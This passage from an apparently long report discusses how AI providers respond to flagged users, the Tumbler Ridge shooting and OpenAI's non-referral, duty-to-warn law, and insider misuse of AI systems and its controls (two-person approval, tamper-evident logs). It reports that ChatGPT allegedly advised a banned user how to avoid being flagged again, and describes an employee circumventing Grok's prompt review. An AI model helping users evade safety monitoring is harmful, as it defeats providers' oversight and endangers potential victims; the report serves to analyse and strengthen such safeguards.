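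This much monitoring would be intolerable on a general chatbot, but it is acceptable for scientists who agreed to it, use the service only for work, and can ask an ordinary chatbot about their health. They will probably worry most that someone will steal their unpublished ideas. Reviewers therefore shouldn't work for a competing laboratory, and the provider shouldn't use the logs to train models or develop its own drugs.

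## What to do about a user who has been flagged

When a detector flags a user, the provider or employer has to decide what to do, usually without knowing whether the flag is right. It can refuse the request, warn the user, reduce the user's access, have a person contact the user, ban the account, or choose on its own initiative to report the user to the police or another authority, which is called a referral.

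### What each response assumes

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A few minutes, or a worse answer | The request is dangerous in most people's hands, whoever sent it |
| Warning | Embarrassment, and perhaps fewer honest questions | The user would stop on learning that somebody had noticed |
| Reduced access | Lost work until someone restores it | The user is fairly likely to misuse that particular capability |
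| Human contact | An awkward conversation, and someone else learns private things | Asking the user would reveal more than the chats do, or the user needs help |
| Ban | The account, the work stored in it, and sometimes income | The user is probably a misuser and can't easily come back |
| Referral | A police visit, detention or criminal charges | Someone may be in serious danger, and the police could do something about it |

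Let p be the chance that the flagged user is misusing the system, B the harm a response prevents if they are, and C the harm it does if they are innocent. The response is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C / (B + C).

Suppose banning an innocent user does half as much harm as banning a guilty user prevents. The provider then needs to be at least 33 percent sure that a user is guilty before banning them. In the earlier example with 100 million accounts, 0.9 percent of the detector's flags were correct before a second review and 46 percent were correct after it, so bans would be justified only for users still flagged after the review.

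Referrals to the police can be worthwhile at much lower odds, because the harm may be a killing. If a mistaken police visit is 1/200 as bad as the attack it might prevent, a referral is worthwhile once the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.5 percent, and almost everyone the provider reports will be harmless. But that threshold is right only if the police always stop the attack. If they stop only one attack in 20, it rises to 9 percent. Every false report also takes up police time, which makes the next report less likely to help.

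OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes several responses to a flagged user. Trained staff read the flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may be notified if the teenager seems acutely distressed, and in April the company planned similar notices for adults, who would choose a trusted contact. OpenAI calls the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This leaves few options between a ban and a call to the police for an adult who seems dangerous to others but has no definite plan.

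### How a sanction can feed a grievance

Employers have long known that punishing someone can make matters worse. In *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) tried to work out how this happens. They selected the 30 of the 49 sabotage cases from the 2005 study that had enough detail, and diagrammed how causes and effects fed back on each other over time.

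A typical case starts with an employer who is too lax. A skilled administrator keeps personal files on the company's servers and nobody objects, so he comes to expect more freedom. Then a new supervisor enforces the rules, or the administrator misses a promotion. All 30 saboteurs had some unmet expectation of this kind. The administrator becomes disgruntled and starts to arrive late or quarrel with coworkers, and his manager reprimands him or restricts his access.

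The reprimand may lead him to behave better, giving the manager no reason to punish him again. Or he may see it as one more thing the company has taken from him, become angrier, behave worse and receive a harsher punishment. Moore and colleagues think the outcome depends largely on his personal predispositions.

Repeated sanctions can reduce bad behavior or make it worse, depending on whether deterrence outweighs resentment. As a toy example, suppose each sanction removes 30 percent of the bad behavior through deterrence but adds 10 percent through resentment. Each round leaves 80 percent of the previous amount, so after five rounds about a third remains. If resentment adds 50 percent instead, each round leaves 120 percent, and after five rounds the behavior is about two and a half times as bad. The manager can't tell from the first reprimand which way an employee will respond over time.

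A disgruntled administrator may create secret accounts or stop making backups. The accounts help him hide what he does next, and being able to hide it can embolden him. His employer may also be in what Moore and colleagues call the trust trap. Managers who trust their staff let monitoring lapse, so they find fewer warning signs, conclude that the risk is low and monitor even less.

Moore and colleagues recommend setting expectations early, enforcing rules consistently, and finding out every way an employee can get into the system before demoting or dismissing him. They also recommend "positive intervention", for example an employee assistance program that offers counseling for personal or work problems. They acknowledge in a footnote that the case data don't show whether any of these measures work.

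The cases include only employees who became saboteurs, so they can't show how often sanctions backfire. An employer should take that risk seriously, especially before dismissing someone with administrator access, but the model is no reason to stop reprimanding people.

### A hospital's warning emails

The evidence for a mild sanction is better. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a controlled trial at a large academic medical center. In 2018, monitoring software flagged 444 employees who had opened patients' records without authorization. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them on the night of the access and sent nothing to the other 225. Four of the warned employees (2 percent) did it again, compared with 90 of the others (40 percent).

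The journal classifies the trial as nonrandomized, and Culbertson led a company that sells this kind of monitoring. The same software counted the repeat offenses, so an employee who switched to a colleague's login would appear to have stopped. Even so, a gap of 38 percentage points is too large to dismiss. Most of these employees were probably curious about a neighbor or relative, and learning that someone had noticed was enough to stop them.

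The research on supportive measures is weaker. Moore and a larger team followed up the 2008 model in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), which included a small exploratory survey of organizations. Organizations whose staff felt better supported tended to report less insider misconduct. Support may reduce misconduct, or well-run organizations may simply have both more support and less misconduct.

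Neither finding transfers easily to strangers with accounts. A hospital knows who its employees are and can end their careers, while a chatbot subscriber can open another account within minutes. An experiment on Twitter gives a better idea of how strangers respond to warnings. In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021) identified users who had posted hateful language and followed someone Twitter had suspended. They warned some of these users that the same could happen to them. Hateful posts fell by about 10 percent over the next week, whereas warnings in the hospital had cut repeat offenses by about 95 percent. The effect on Twitter faded within a month.

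A determined misuser also learns from a warning what the provider has noticed. Warnings therefore seem best for minor violations by people who didn't know the rule or didn't expect anyone to enforce it. If a chat suggests serious violence, someone should read it before any automatic message goes out. A provider could easily test warnings by sending them to a random half of the accounts flagged for minor violations and counting how many users in each half are flagged again, including on new accounts with the same payment details.

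Support is a fairly practical response to employees who misuse their employer's AI assistant, since the employer can change their workload or pay for counseling. An AI provider can't fix a subscriber's problems at work, but it can suggest a crisis line, and it can avoid creating a new grievance by explaining its bans and answering appeals quickly.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

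OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting that an automated system had detected her account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After her name became public, the company discovered a second account that its system for catching returning users had missed, and reported it to the police.

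O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, the company would have referred the June 2025 account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to CJDC-TV.

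The letter dates the work on the criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in use by then, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence, and this account might have come up for review again. Any provider that lowers its threshold should recheck its recent cases, which would take far less work than reviewing every account.

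The most detailed account of the chats comes from Mark Follman of Mother Jones, who reviewed significant portions of them. He described long violent fantasies about mass killings and talk of becoming notorious in an interview with Vennavally-Rao (2026) for *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. On the second account, the user told ChatGPT about the ban. The chatbot reportedly explained why the company had flagged her and advised her on how to avoid being flagged again, although it refused some of her requests. On the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of school shootings.

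The victims' families began suing OpenAI in California in April. On September 21, the province and the local school board also sued there, seeking the cost of the emergency response, health care and a new school. Much of what people repeat about the case comes from these filings, and no court has tested it.

| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the first account in June 2025 and didn't tell the police | OpenAI says so itself |
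| OpenAI learned of the second account only after the shooting | OpenAI says so itself |
| Some safety staff wanted to alert the police | The Wall Street Journal reported it |
| ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid another flag | Mother Jones reported it from the chats |
| Reviewers recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused | The province alleges it |
| Leaders kept quiet to hide how much violent talk ChatGPT receives | The families allege it |
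| A call to the police could have prevented the shooting | The province alleges it |
| OpenAI's systems flagged the second account | Nobody outside the company knows |

*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegations, and *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (Reuters, 2026) reports the families'. The dispute over the reviewers matters most. Staff may reasonably disagree about a difficult case, and a company can't call the police every time one of them is worried. But OpenAI would look far worse if the trained reviewers agreed that the shooter was dangerous and executives overruled them to protect the company's image.

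In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. In November, it argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free speech protection as books and video games, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). It also wanted the shooter's chats to stay sealed, but a federal judge has since ordered their release with most of the redactions removed (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). The chats should show what the reviewers could have known in June 2025, but not what the police would have done.

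The province's privacy commissioner wants to know whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately, including whether its responses could influence behavior. This is separate from the question of whether OpenAI should have told the police. The commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and for details of the shooter's interactions with its products. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that the company didn't comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. The company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

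The case also shows a weakness of bans. Closing the shooter's account removed her access only until she opened another, and it left OpenAI unable to see what she was doing. A ban works reasonably well against a spammer, who needs many accounts and loses money each time one closes. It does little to stop a person whom reviewers consider dangerous, because she needs only one account and the ban doesn't affect whatever else she may be planning. A provider that bans someone for violent content should at least have a trained person decide whether anyone else needs to know, and record the reasons.

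### What happens after a report

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company said that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. It didn't say which countries they went to, how many led to arrests, or how many there had been in earlier quarters. The total alone doesn't show how many referrals involved real plots and how many were mistakes. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including these figures.

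The most useful information OpenAI could add is what the police found. If it asked them to report back on each case, it could publish how many users had a weapon or an intended victim and how many posed no apparent danger. Some police forces wouldn't answer, and some users who seemed harmless might have been dangerous, but even partial results would show whether the threshold was badly wrong.

One of the two cases OpenAI cited as support is still in dispute. A 36-year-old Brazilian farmer had allegedly discussed with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in detention before being released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators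 couldn't tell which ideas came from him and which came from the chatbot. A referral should include both sides of the relevant conversation.

Anthropic also reports users. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two cases about six weeks apart. In one, a man told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. The company banned him and contacted the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. He told a reporter that he had been joking, and by September 4 the police hadn't arrested him.

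The second user was a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida. Early one Saturday morning, she told Claude she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), she faces a charge of making a written threat, a second-degree felony. The sheriff said she admitted to using Claude as a diary.

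Based on the published facts, both reports seem reasonable, since each user named a target and claimed to have a gun. The delay in the first case is harder to understand. If the reviewers thought the threat was credible enough to call the police, more than three days was far too long to wait, though they may not have seen the messages until Monday. Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold.

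Threat assessors also treat diary entries as leakage, so the Florida woman's explanation doesn't show that she is harmless. But it may matter to the criminal charge, because Florida's law covers threats that a person sends or posts in a way that lets someone else view them, and she may not have realized that anyone could. A provider could reduce this confusion by telling users plainly, in the chat, that staff may read flagged conversations and report serious threats. Some dangerous people would then say less, but fewer people would face a felony charge over something they thought was private.

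Providers also make the opposite mistake. A woman suing OpenAI alleges that she reported a user who was stalking her, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. The user later faced four felony charges over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. These are allegations too. A warning from a victim is especially valuable because it comes from outside the chats, so a provider should have someone answer such reports quickly.

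### Mistaken bans

A mistaken flag can stand even after the facts are known. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the images as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022, but Google refused to restore the account. He lost years of email and photos, along with his phone number. The detector's error was understandable, but Google should have corrected it on appeal.

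Security professionals are at particular risk of a mistaken ban because a paid tester may ask for the same attack as an intruder. Suppose a provider bans a tester halfway through a job for a bank. The tester may miss a deadline and lose the client, and can't use the chats as proof of innocence because they are what looked suspicious. A contract signed by the bank would settle the matter in minutes if someone at the provider read it. In the first half of 2026, 11 percent of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded, so appeals correct some mistakes, but the company doesn't publish how many of those appeals came from security testers.

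A fair process would give the user the general reason for the flag and the date of the activity, accept evidence from outside the chats, and send the case to someone who didn't make the original decision. It would also preserve the user's files until the appeal ends. Providers have some reason to be vague, because a precise explanation could help a misuser avoid the next flag. But an intruder would learn almost nothing new from "we think you attacked a computer system without permission", while a security tester hired to do the work would know to send the contract.

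A provider often doesn't need to ban a flagged user while it investigates. If the user is a security tester, for example, it can stop helping with attacks but still let them write reports. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the tester has lost a few days' work on one task rather than the whole account.

### The argument for a duty to warn

The families and the province argue that OpenAI had a legal duty to act, and they base their argument on a killing in 1969. A student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the student but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and the student killed her.

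In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens if they recognize the danger, or should have recognized it by the standards of their profession. No court has applied this duty to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a reading of the province's complaint that Sharma researched with Claude.

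American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from another person's violence, so the plaintiffs need to show a special relationship like the one between therapist and patient. A lonely user may tell a chatbot as much as a patient tells a therapist, and the provider has a record of it. But therapists take on patients one at a time and are trained to assess them, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and its staff know hardly any of them. The comparison is therefore weak for an ordinary account. It becomes stronger once a trained reviewer has read someone's chats and considered calling the police, because the provider has then assessed that person individually.

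The plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. Sharma's table lists this claim as negligent undertaking. To win on it, the plaintiffs may have to show that the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI to do that job.

The plaintiffs also have to show that the violence was foreseeable. A flag alone would be poor evidence, since most flags are wrong, so they emphasize their allegation that human reviewers identified a credible risk. Their argument for foreseeability is strong if the company's records confirm this, but much weaker if the reviewers saw disturbing fantasies and couldn't agree on what they meant. Anyone who reads the chats now also knows that violence followed, which may make it seem more foreseeable than it was.

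Basing the duty to warn on what reviewers knew also gives providers a reason not to review chats. A provider that never reads its users' chats would never have to warn anyone, and it could present this as a privacy feature. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring large consumer services to have a process for reviewing serious threats, but a court deciding one lawsuit can't easily design one.

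The third requirement is an identifiable victim. Tarasoff's killer didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out whom he meant. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a youth in custody said he would kill some young child in his neighborhood. The county released him without warning anyone, and he killed a five-year-old boy. The court that decided *Tarasoff* found no duty to warn, because the threat could have meant any child there. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account contained fantasies about mass killing but no particular school, OpenAI can rely on this decision.

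The plaintiffs can reply that they wanted a call to the police, who could have visited her without knowing whom she might attack. Canadian law is somewhat more favorable to them. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man had told a psychiatrist about his plan to kill prostitutes in one part of Vancouver, and Canada's Supreme Court accepted that a threat to an identifiable group could justify breaking confidentiality. But the decision allowed the psychiatrist to disclose the threat without requiring disclosure.

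Finally, the warning must have had a reasonable chance of preventing the harm. The province asserts in its complaint that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented it. The *Tarasoff* case gives some reason for doubt, because the psychologist told the police and Tarasoff was still killed. If officers had visited the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025, they might have taken away any guns in the house or found her help, or they might have met a polite teenager and left. OpenAI has already told the court that the case involves local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation, so it will probably argue that others had better opportunities to prevent the attack. Lee's *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* also describes the legal theory as new and the obstacles as real.

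Even if every premise holds, a general duty to warn could do more harm than good. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* warned that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that therapists would have too many people committed. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states before and after they adopted such duties and found that mandatory ones raised homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may have hidden their violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Homicide rates change for many reasons, so one comparison can't settle the matter, but it shows that a duty to warn doesn't automatically save lives. Chatbot users can switch more easily than patients can, including to an unmonitored model on their own computer.

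A law that penalized providers for failing to report, but not for false reports, would also encourage them to report almost everything. This has already happened with child abuse material, which American law requires online services to report. In a Stanford study of that system, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) found that police received so many reports, many of them poor, that they struggled to pick out the urgent ones.

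A narrow duty to report seems defensible despite these objections. It would apply when a trained reviewer has concluded that a user poses a serious danger to a person or an identifiable group, such as the pupils of a school. It would protect providers that report in good faith and require them to publish what became of their reports. It wouldn't cover every future attacker, and it might not have covered this one, depending on what the reviewers concluded in June 2025.

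### Legislation in Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content, and have crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (The Canadian Press, 2026). A crisis protocol could mean showing the user a helpline number or calling the police, so much depends on the details. The Government of British Columbia (2026) asked for national standards with "clear reporting thresholds", and *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the bill fell short of what the province wanted. Canada's private-sector privacy law already lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security,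 so OpenAI probably could have reported the account in 2025 if it had judged the danger to be urgent.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets a provider give the contents of messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Congress wrote the act in 1986 with messages between people in mind, so it may not cover conversations with a chatbot. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither law requires a provider to report a threat against someone else.

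California has also narrowed the duty that *Tarasoff* created. Since 1985, therapists there have been liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. They can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Under the same rule, an AI company would have to report the Florida analyst who named his former girlfriend and set a deadline, but probably not someone who fantasized about shooting strangers.

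## Misuse by staff who run or monitor an AI system

Authorized users include the staff who read flagged chats, ban accounts and call the police, as well as the engineers and administrators who keep the system running. These staff resemble traditional insiders more than other users do, and some of them run the monitoring.

### What privileged access allows

Most AI products start every conversation with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that users normally don't see. Anyone who can edit it can change what the model tells every user. An administrator at a company that deploys an AI assistant can often edit its system prompt, connect it to more files and read employees' prompts. The provider would see nothing odd, because the administrator has permission to do all of this.

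Some of a provider's staff can switch off safety filters or read many customers' chats, and some use models that nobody outside the company has. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic had Mythos Preview in internal use for at least six weeks before announcing it, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions of their models for testing. These lack the usual safety filters, so an employee with access to one can get dangerous help without having to bypass the filters as an outsider would. Staff with enough access could also sabotage the training of the next model, or copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it where the company has no control.

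### The changes to Grok's instructions

There are few public cases of such misuse at AI companies. The best known concerns Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also answers users on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. X users reported the problem, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, and Grok seemed normal again the next day. xAI said an employee had changed the system prompt without authorization. Its review process for such changes "was circumvented", according to the company's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

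xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. After the second one, it promised extra checks on employees who edit the prompt. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated after South Africa*. It didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports.

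Users caught the May change within hours because it was crude. If someone had told Grok to slightly favor one company's products, probably no single conversation would have revealed the change. Publishing the prompts makes such changes easier to catch, since anyone can look for a suspicious line. But outsiders have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and staff can also change a model's answers through its training or filters. Outsiders have only xAI's word that the May change was unauthorized.

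### The Akhter brothers

Opexus, a contractor that hosts records for US government agencies, hired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter as engineers in 2023 and 2024. Both had gone to prison after pleading guilty in 2015 to fraud and hacking offenses. Opexus told CyberScoop that it had run seven-year background checks, which missed the convictions. According to Bloomberg News' *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an Opexus client, found the convictions when it ran its own check before giving Sohaib access to bank data.

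Opexus fired the brothers on a video call on February 18, 2025, but left Muneeb's access active. He began deleting databases during the call and copied 1,805 files to a USB drive more than an hour after it. The brothers deleted about 96 databases over several hours, according to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*. In May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing a gun. Muneeb had pleaded guilty in April to computer fraud and wire fraud, and the court has scheduled a sentencing hearing for December 16, according to the Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*.

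Being fired was also the most common trigger in the 2005 sabotage study, but the brothers' misuse began before they were fired. On February 1, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a discrimination complaint through a government website that Opexus maintained. Sohaib looked it up, and it was then used to access that person's email account. Opexus would have saved the databases if it had cut off the brothers' access before the call, but that would have been too late to protect the complainant's privacy.

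AI played only a small part in the case. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, Muneeb allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs about a minute after deleting a Homeland Security database. The deletion had already happened, so an AI provider could hardly have prevented it. The question alone would not have shown misuse either, because honest administrators also ask how to clear logs when a disk fills up. It was more useful afterward, as evidence for prosecutors.

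### How twelve NSA cases came to light

There are few cases from AI companies, so the best evidence on how staff who misuse their access get caught comes from other systems that let staff look up private individuals. A reviewer who can open any user's chats has a similar power.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) described 12 confirmed cases since January 2003 in which people deliberately misused the agency's systems. Most had looked up partners, former partners or people they had met.

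| What exposed the misuse | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A confession or a polygraph test | 5 | A man admitted in 2011 that he had looked up his girlfriend's phone records in 2004 |
| An audit of searches | 4 | A man looked up a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day, and an audit found it four days later |
| The compliance office | 1 | A man repeatedly searched for his girlfriend's phone number in 2005 and 2006 |
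| A victim who told a colleague | 1 | A man had listened to women's calls over about five years |
| Not stated | 1 | A man had targeted three women between 2001 and 2003 |

Audits could catch misuse quickly, but they had not caught the five people who confessed or took a polygraph, or the man whose victim became suspicious. Some of the five came forward within a year, so an audit might still have caught them later. Without the polygraph, the man who waited seven years would almost certainly never have been caught. AI companies can't easily use polygraphs, because American law bars most private employers from testing their staff with them.

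Punishment was light for most of the civilians. Seven of the nine resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them.

### Police officers and license-plate cameras

Flock, an American company, runs a network of more than 120,000 roadside cameras that read license plates. A police officer can type in a plate number and see where the car has been, without a warrant. By August 2026, authorities had charged at least 50 officers with misusing such systems or accused them of doing so, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). In 26 of the cases, investigators said the officers had spied on current or former partners, a former partner's new partner, or women they wanted to meet.

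Flock's system was involved in 46 of these cases and has 140,000 active users, so there is about one known case for every 3,000 users. That number, which an investor in Flock called "infinitesimally small", includes only officers who were caught, and more cases have appeared as people have started looking. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026), a running list from a civil liberties law firm, includes five officers in Indianapolis who faced charges in August and September.

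Most of the cases on the list were discovered because victims complained to the police, usually about stalking in general. Only a few began with an internal investigation. Colleagues occasionally noticed the misuse. In Orange City, Florida, one caught an officer who had looked up his former girlfriend's license plate at least 69 times, according to 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*. Reporters found several more cases by reading search logs that police departments had made public.

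Victims of misuse by an AI company's staff would be much less likely to notice it than the victims in the police cases. Many of the women became suspicious because the officer told them where they had been. If an employee quietly read or sold a stranger's chats, the stranger would see no sign of it. Providers therefore can't rely on complaints, even though complaints exposed most of the police cases.

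### Requiring a second person

Two-person control applies separation of duties to a single sensitive action. For example, one engineer proposes a change to the system prompt, and the software applies it only after a second engineer has read and approved it. A provider could require the same for switching off a filter, deleting records, copying a model's weights or using a version without safeguards. Delaney and colleagues call this "multi-party authorization" and include it among the safeguards that developers should report.

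Software has to enforce the rule that a second person must approve any change to an AI system's prompt. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but an employee got around it. If the software that runs Grok had blocked unapproved changes, the employee would have needed an accomplice or a technical way past the block.

The second person also has to be independent of the first. If Opexus had required two engineers to approve each deletion, one Akhter brother could have proposed it and the other approved it. Choosing the reviewer at random makes such collusion harder. In a team of 50 engineers, the software would pick a given accomplice only one time in 49. But if the conspirators can withdraw and resubmit a request unchallenged, 20 attempts raise their chance to about a third. The system should therefore count withdrawn requests as well as approved ones.

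A tired reviewer who approves everything provides little protection. The provider could test for this by occasionally submitting a harmless but clearly improper change and seeing whether anyone objects.

Two-person control is least practical for urgent work and for work that staff do all day, such as reading flagged chats. The Institute for Justice and other groups want officers to get a warrant before each license plate search, which would make a judge the second person. A former police commander objected in The Washington Post that officers usually need plate information quickly. A reviewer who sees a chat about a shooting planned for that afternoon also needs to act quickly. In an emergency, the system could let one person act immediately while alerting a second, who then has to check the reason within a day or so.

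### Logs that staff can't alter

A log helps against administrators only if they can't edit it. The simplest protection is to copy each entry immediately to a separate system they don't control. Advice on clearing Opexus's logs would have been of little use to Muneeb Akhter if the logs had already been copied to such a system.

A log can also reveal tampering. The software computes a short fingerprint from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later deletes or changes an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor. The auditor can then detect that the log was rewritten without holding any of its private data.

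These measures protect the record but don't ensure that it is accurate. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his former wife more than 1,000 times. An officer in Wisconsin admitted labeling searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks, according to the criminal complaint. In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group found that 85 percent of the stated reasons for searches were a single word, such as "suspicious", and that officers had linked fewer than 3 percent of searches to a criminal case.

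In most of the police cases, though, officers didn't need to tamper with the log because nobody was reading it. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for his former girlfriend and people she knew. By contrast, an audit in Little Rock, Arkansas, caught an officer who had made 28 searches over ten days.

Reviewing the log can be fairly easy to automate. In April 2026, Flock introduced a tool that looks for officers who search for the same vehicle repeatedly or while off duty. It flagged a Kentucky officer who had allegedly tracked his former girlfriend more than 2,000 times, Morales reported for CNN. But the tool is optional, and only about one police agency in four had turned it on by August. Ordinary audits can also catch misuse. A police department in Mooresville, North Carolina, found an officer's alleged searches for her boyfriend's former wife during its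 own review (Shapiro, 2026, *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras*).

Detecting this kind of misuse should be much easier than finding misusers among millions of chatbot subscribers. A reviewer at an AI company should have a reason for opening each chat, such as an automated flag, an appeal or a court order. Software can list every access with no recorded reason, and someone can ask the reviewer to explain it. If the company keeps good records, few innocent accesses should be listed. But even a perfect log may reveal a single harmful act, such as copying a model's weights, only after the damage is done.

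### Who audits the monitors

A Milwaukee detective investigating a fellow officer's misuse of Flock now faces charges of misusing it himself. Someone outside the monitoring team therefore needs to audit the team's access. Ideally, auditors choose their own samples, don't report to the people they audit, and can take their findings to someone else if managers ignore them.

Opexus, for example, told customers that it had no evidence that the brothers had taken sensitive customer information. Mandiant, an outside security firm, then found the 1,805 copied files. Mandiant was independent of Opexus's engineers but less clearly of its owner, because a law firm that had advised the owner on a merger had hired it. Even so, Mandiant's findings contradicted what Opexus had told customers, and a federal agency that compared the two raised "serious concerns" about how Opexus had responded.

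Auditors still depend on what the organization records and shows them. A provider can reduce this dependence by letting users do some of the checking. Victims of the plate searches found out about them through Have I Been Flocked, a website that lets people check their own plates against published police logs. Estonia lets patients see who has looked at their medical records. An AI provider can't publish its users' chats, but it could tell users when an employee has opened theirs, delaying the notice during an active investigation. A user who had never appealed a ban or contacted support might then ask why someone had read six months of their conversations.

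### Reporting on models used inside the company

Regulators and the public know little about how AI developers control their own staff. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but let developers decide what to include. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a common standard for both laws that would also suit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

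Under their proposal, a developer would have to argue that a new internal model is acceptably safe whenever it is substantially more capable or riskier than the last one. It would report separately on models that misbehave by themselves and on staff who misuse them. For staff, the report would cover three factors:

| Factor | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Means | How much more the internal model helps with weapons or hacking than public models do, and whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
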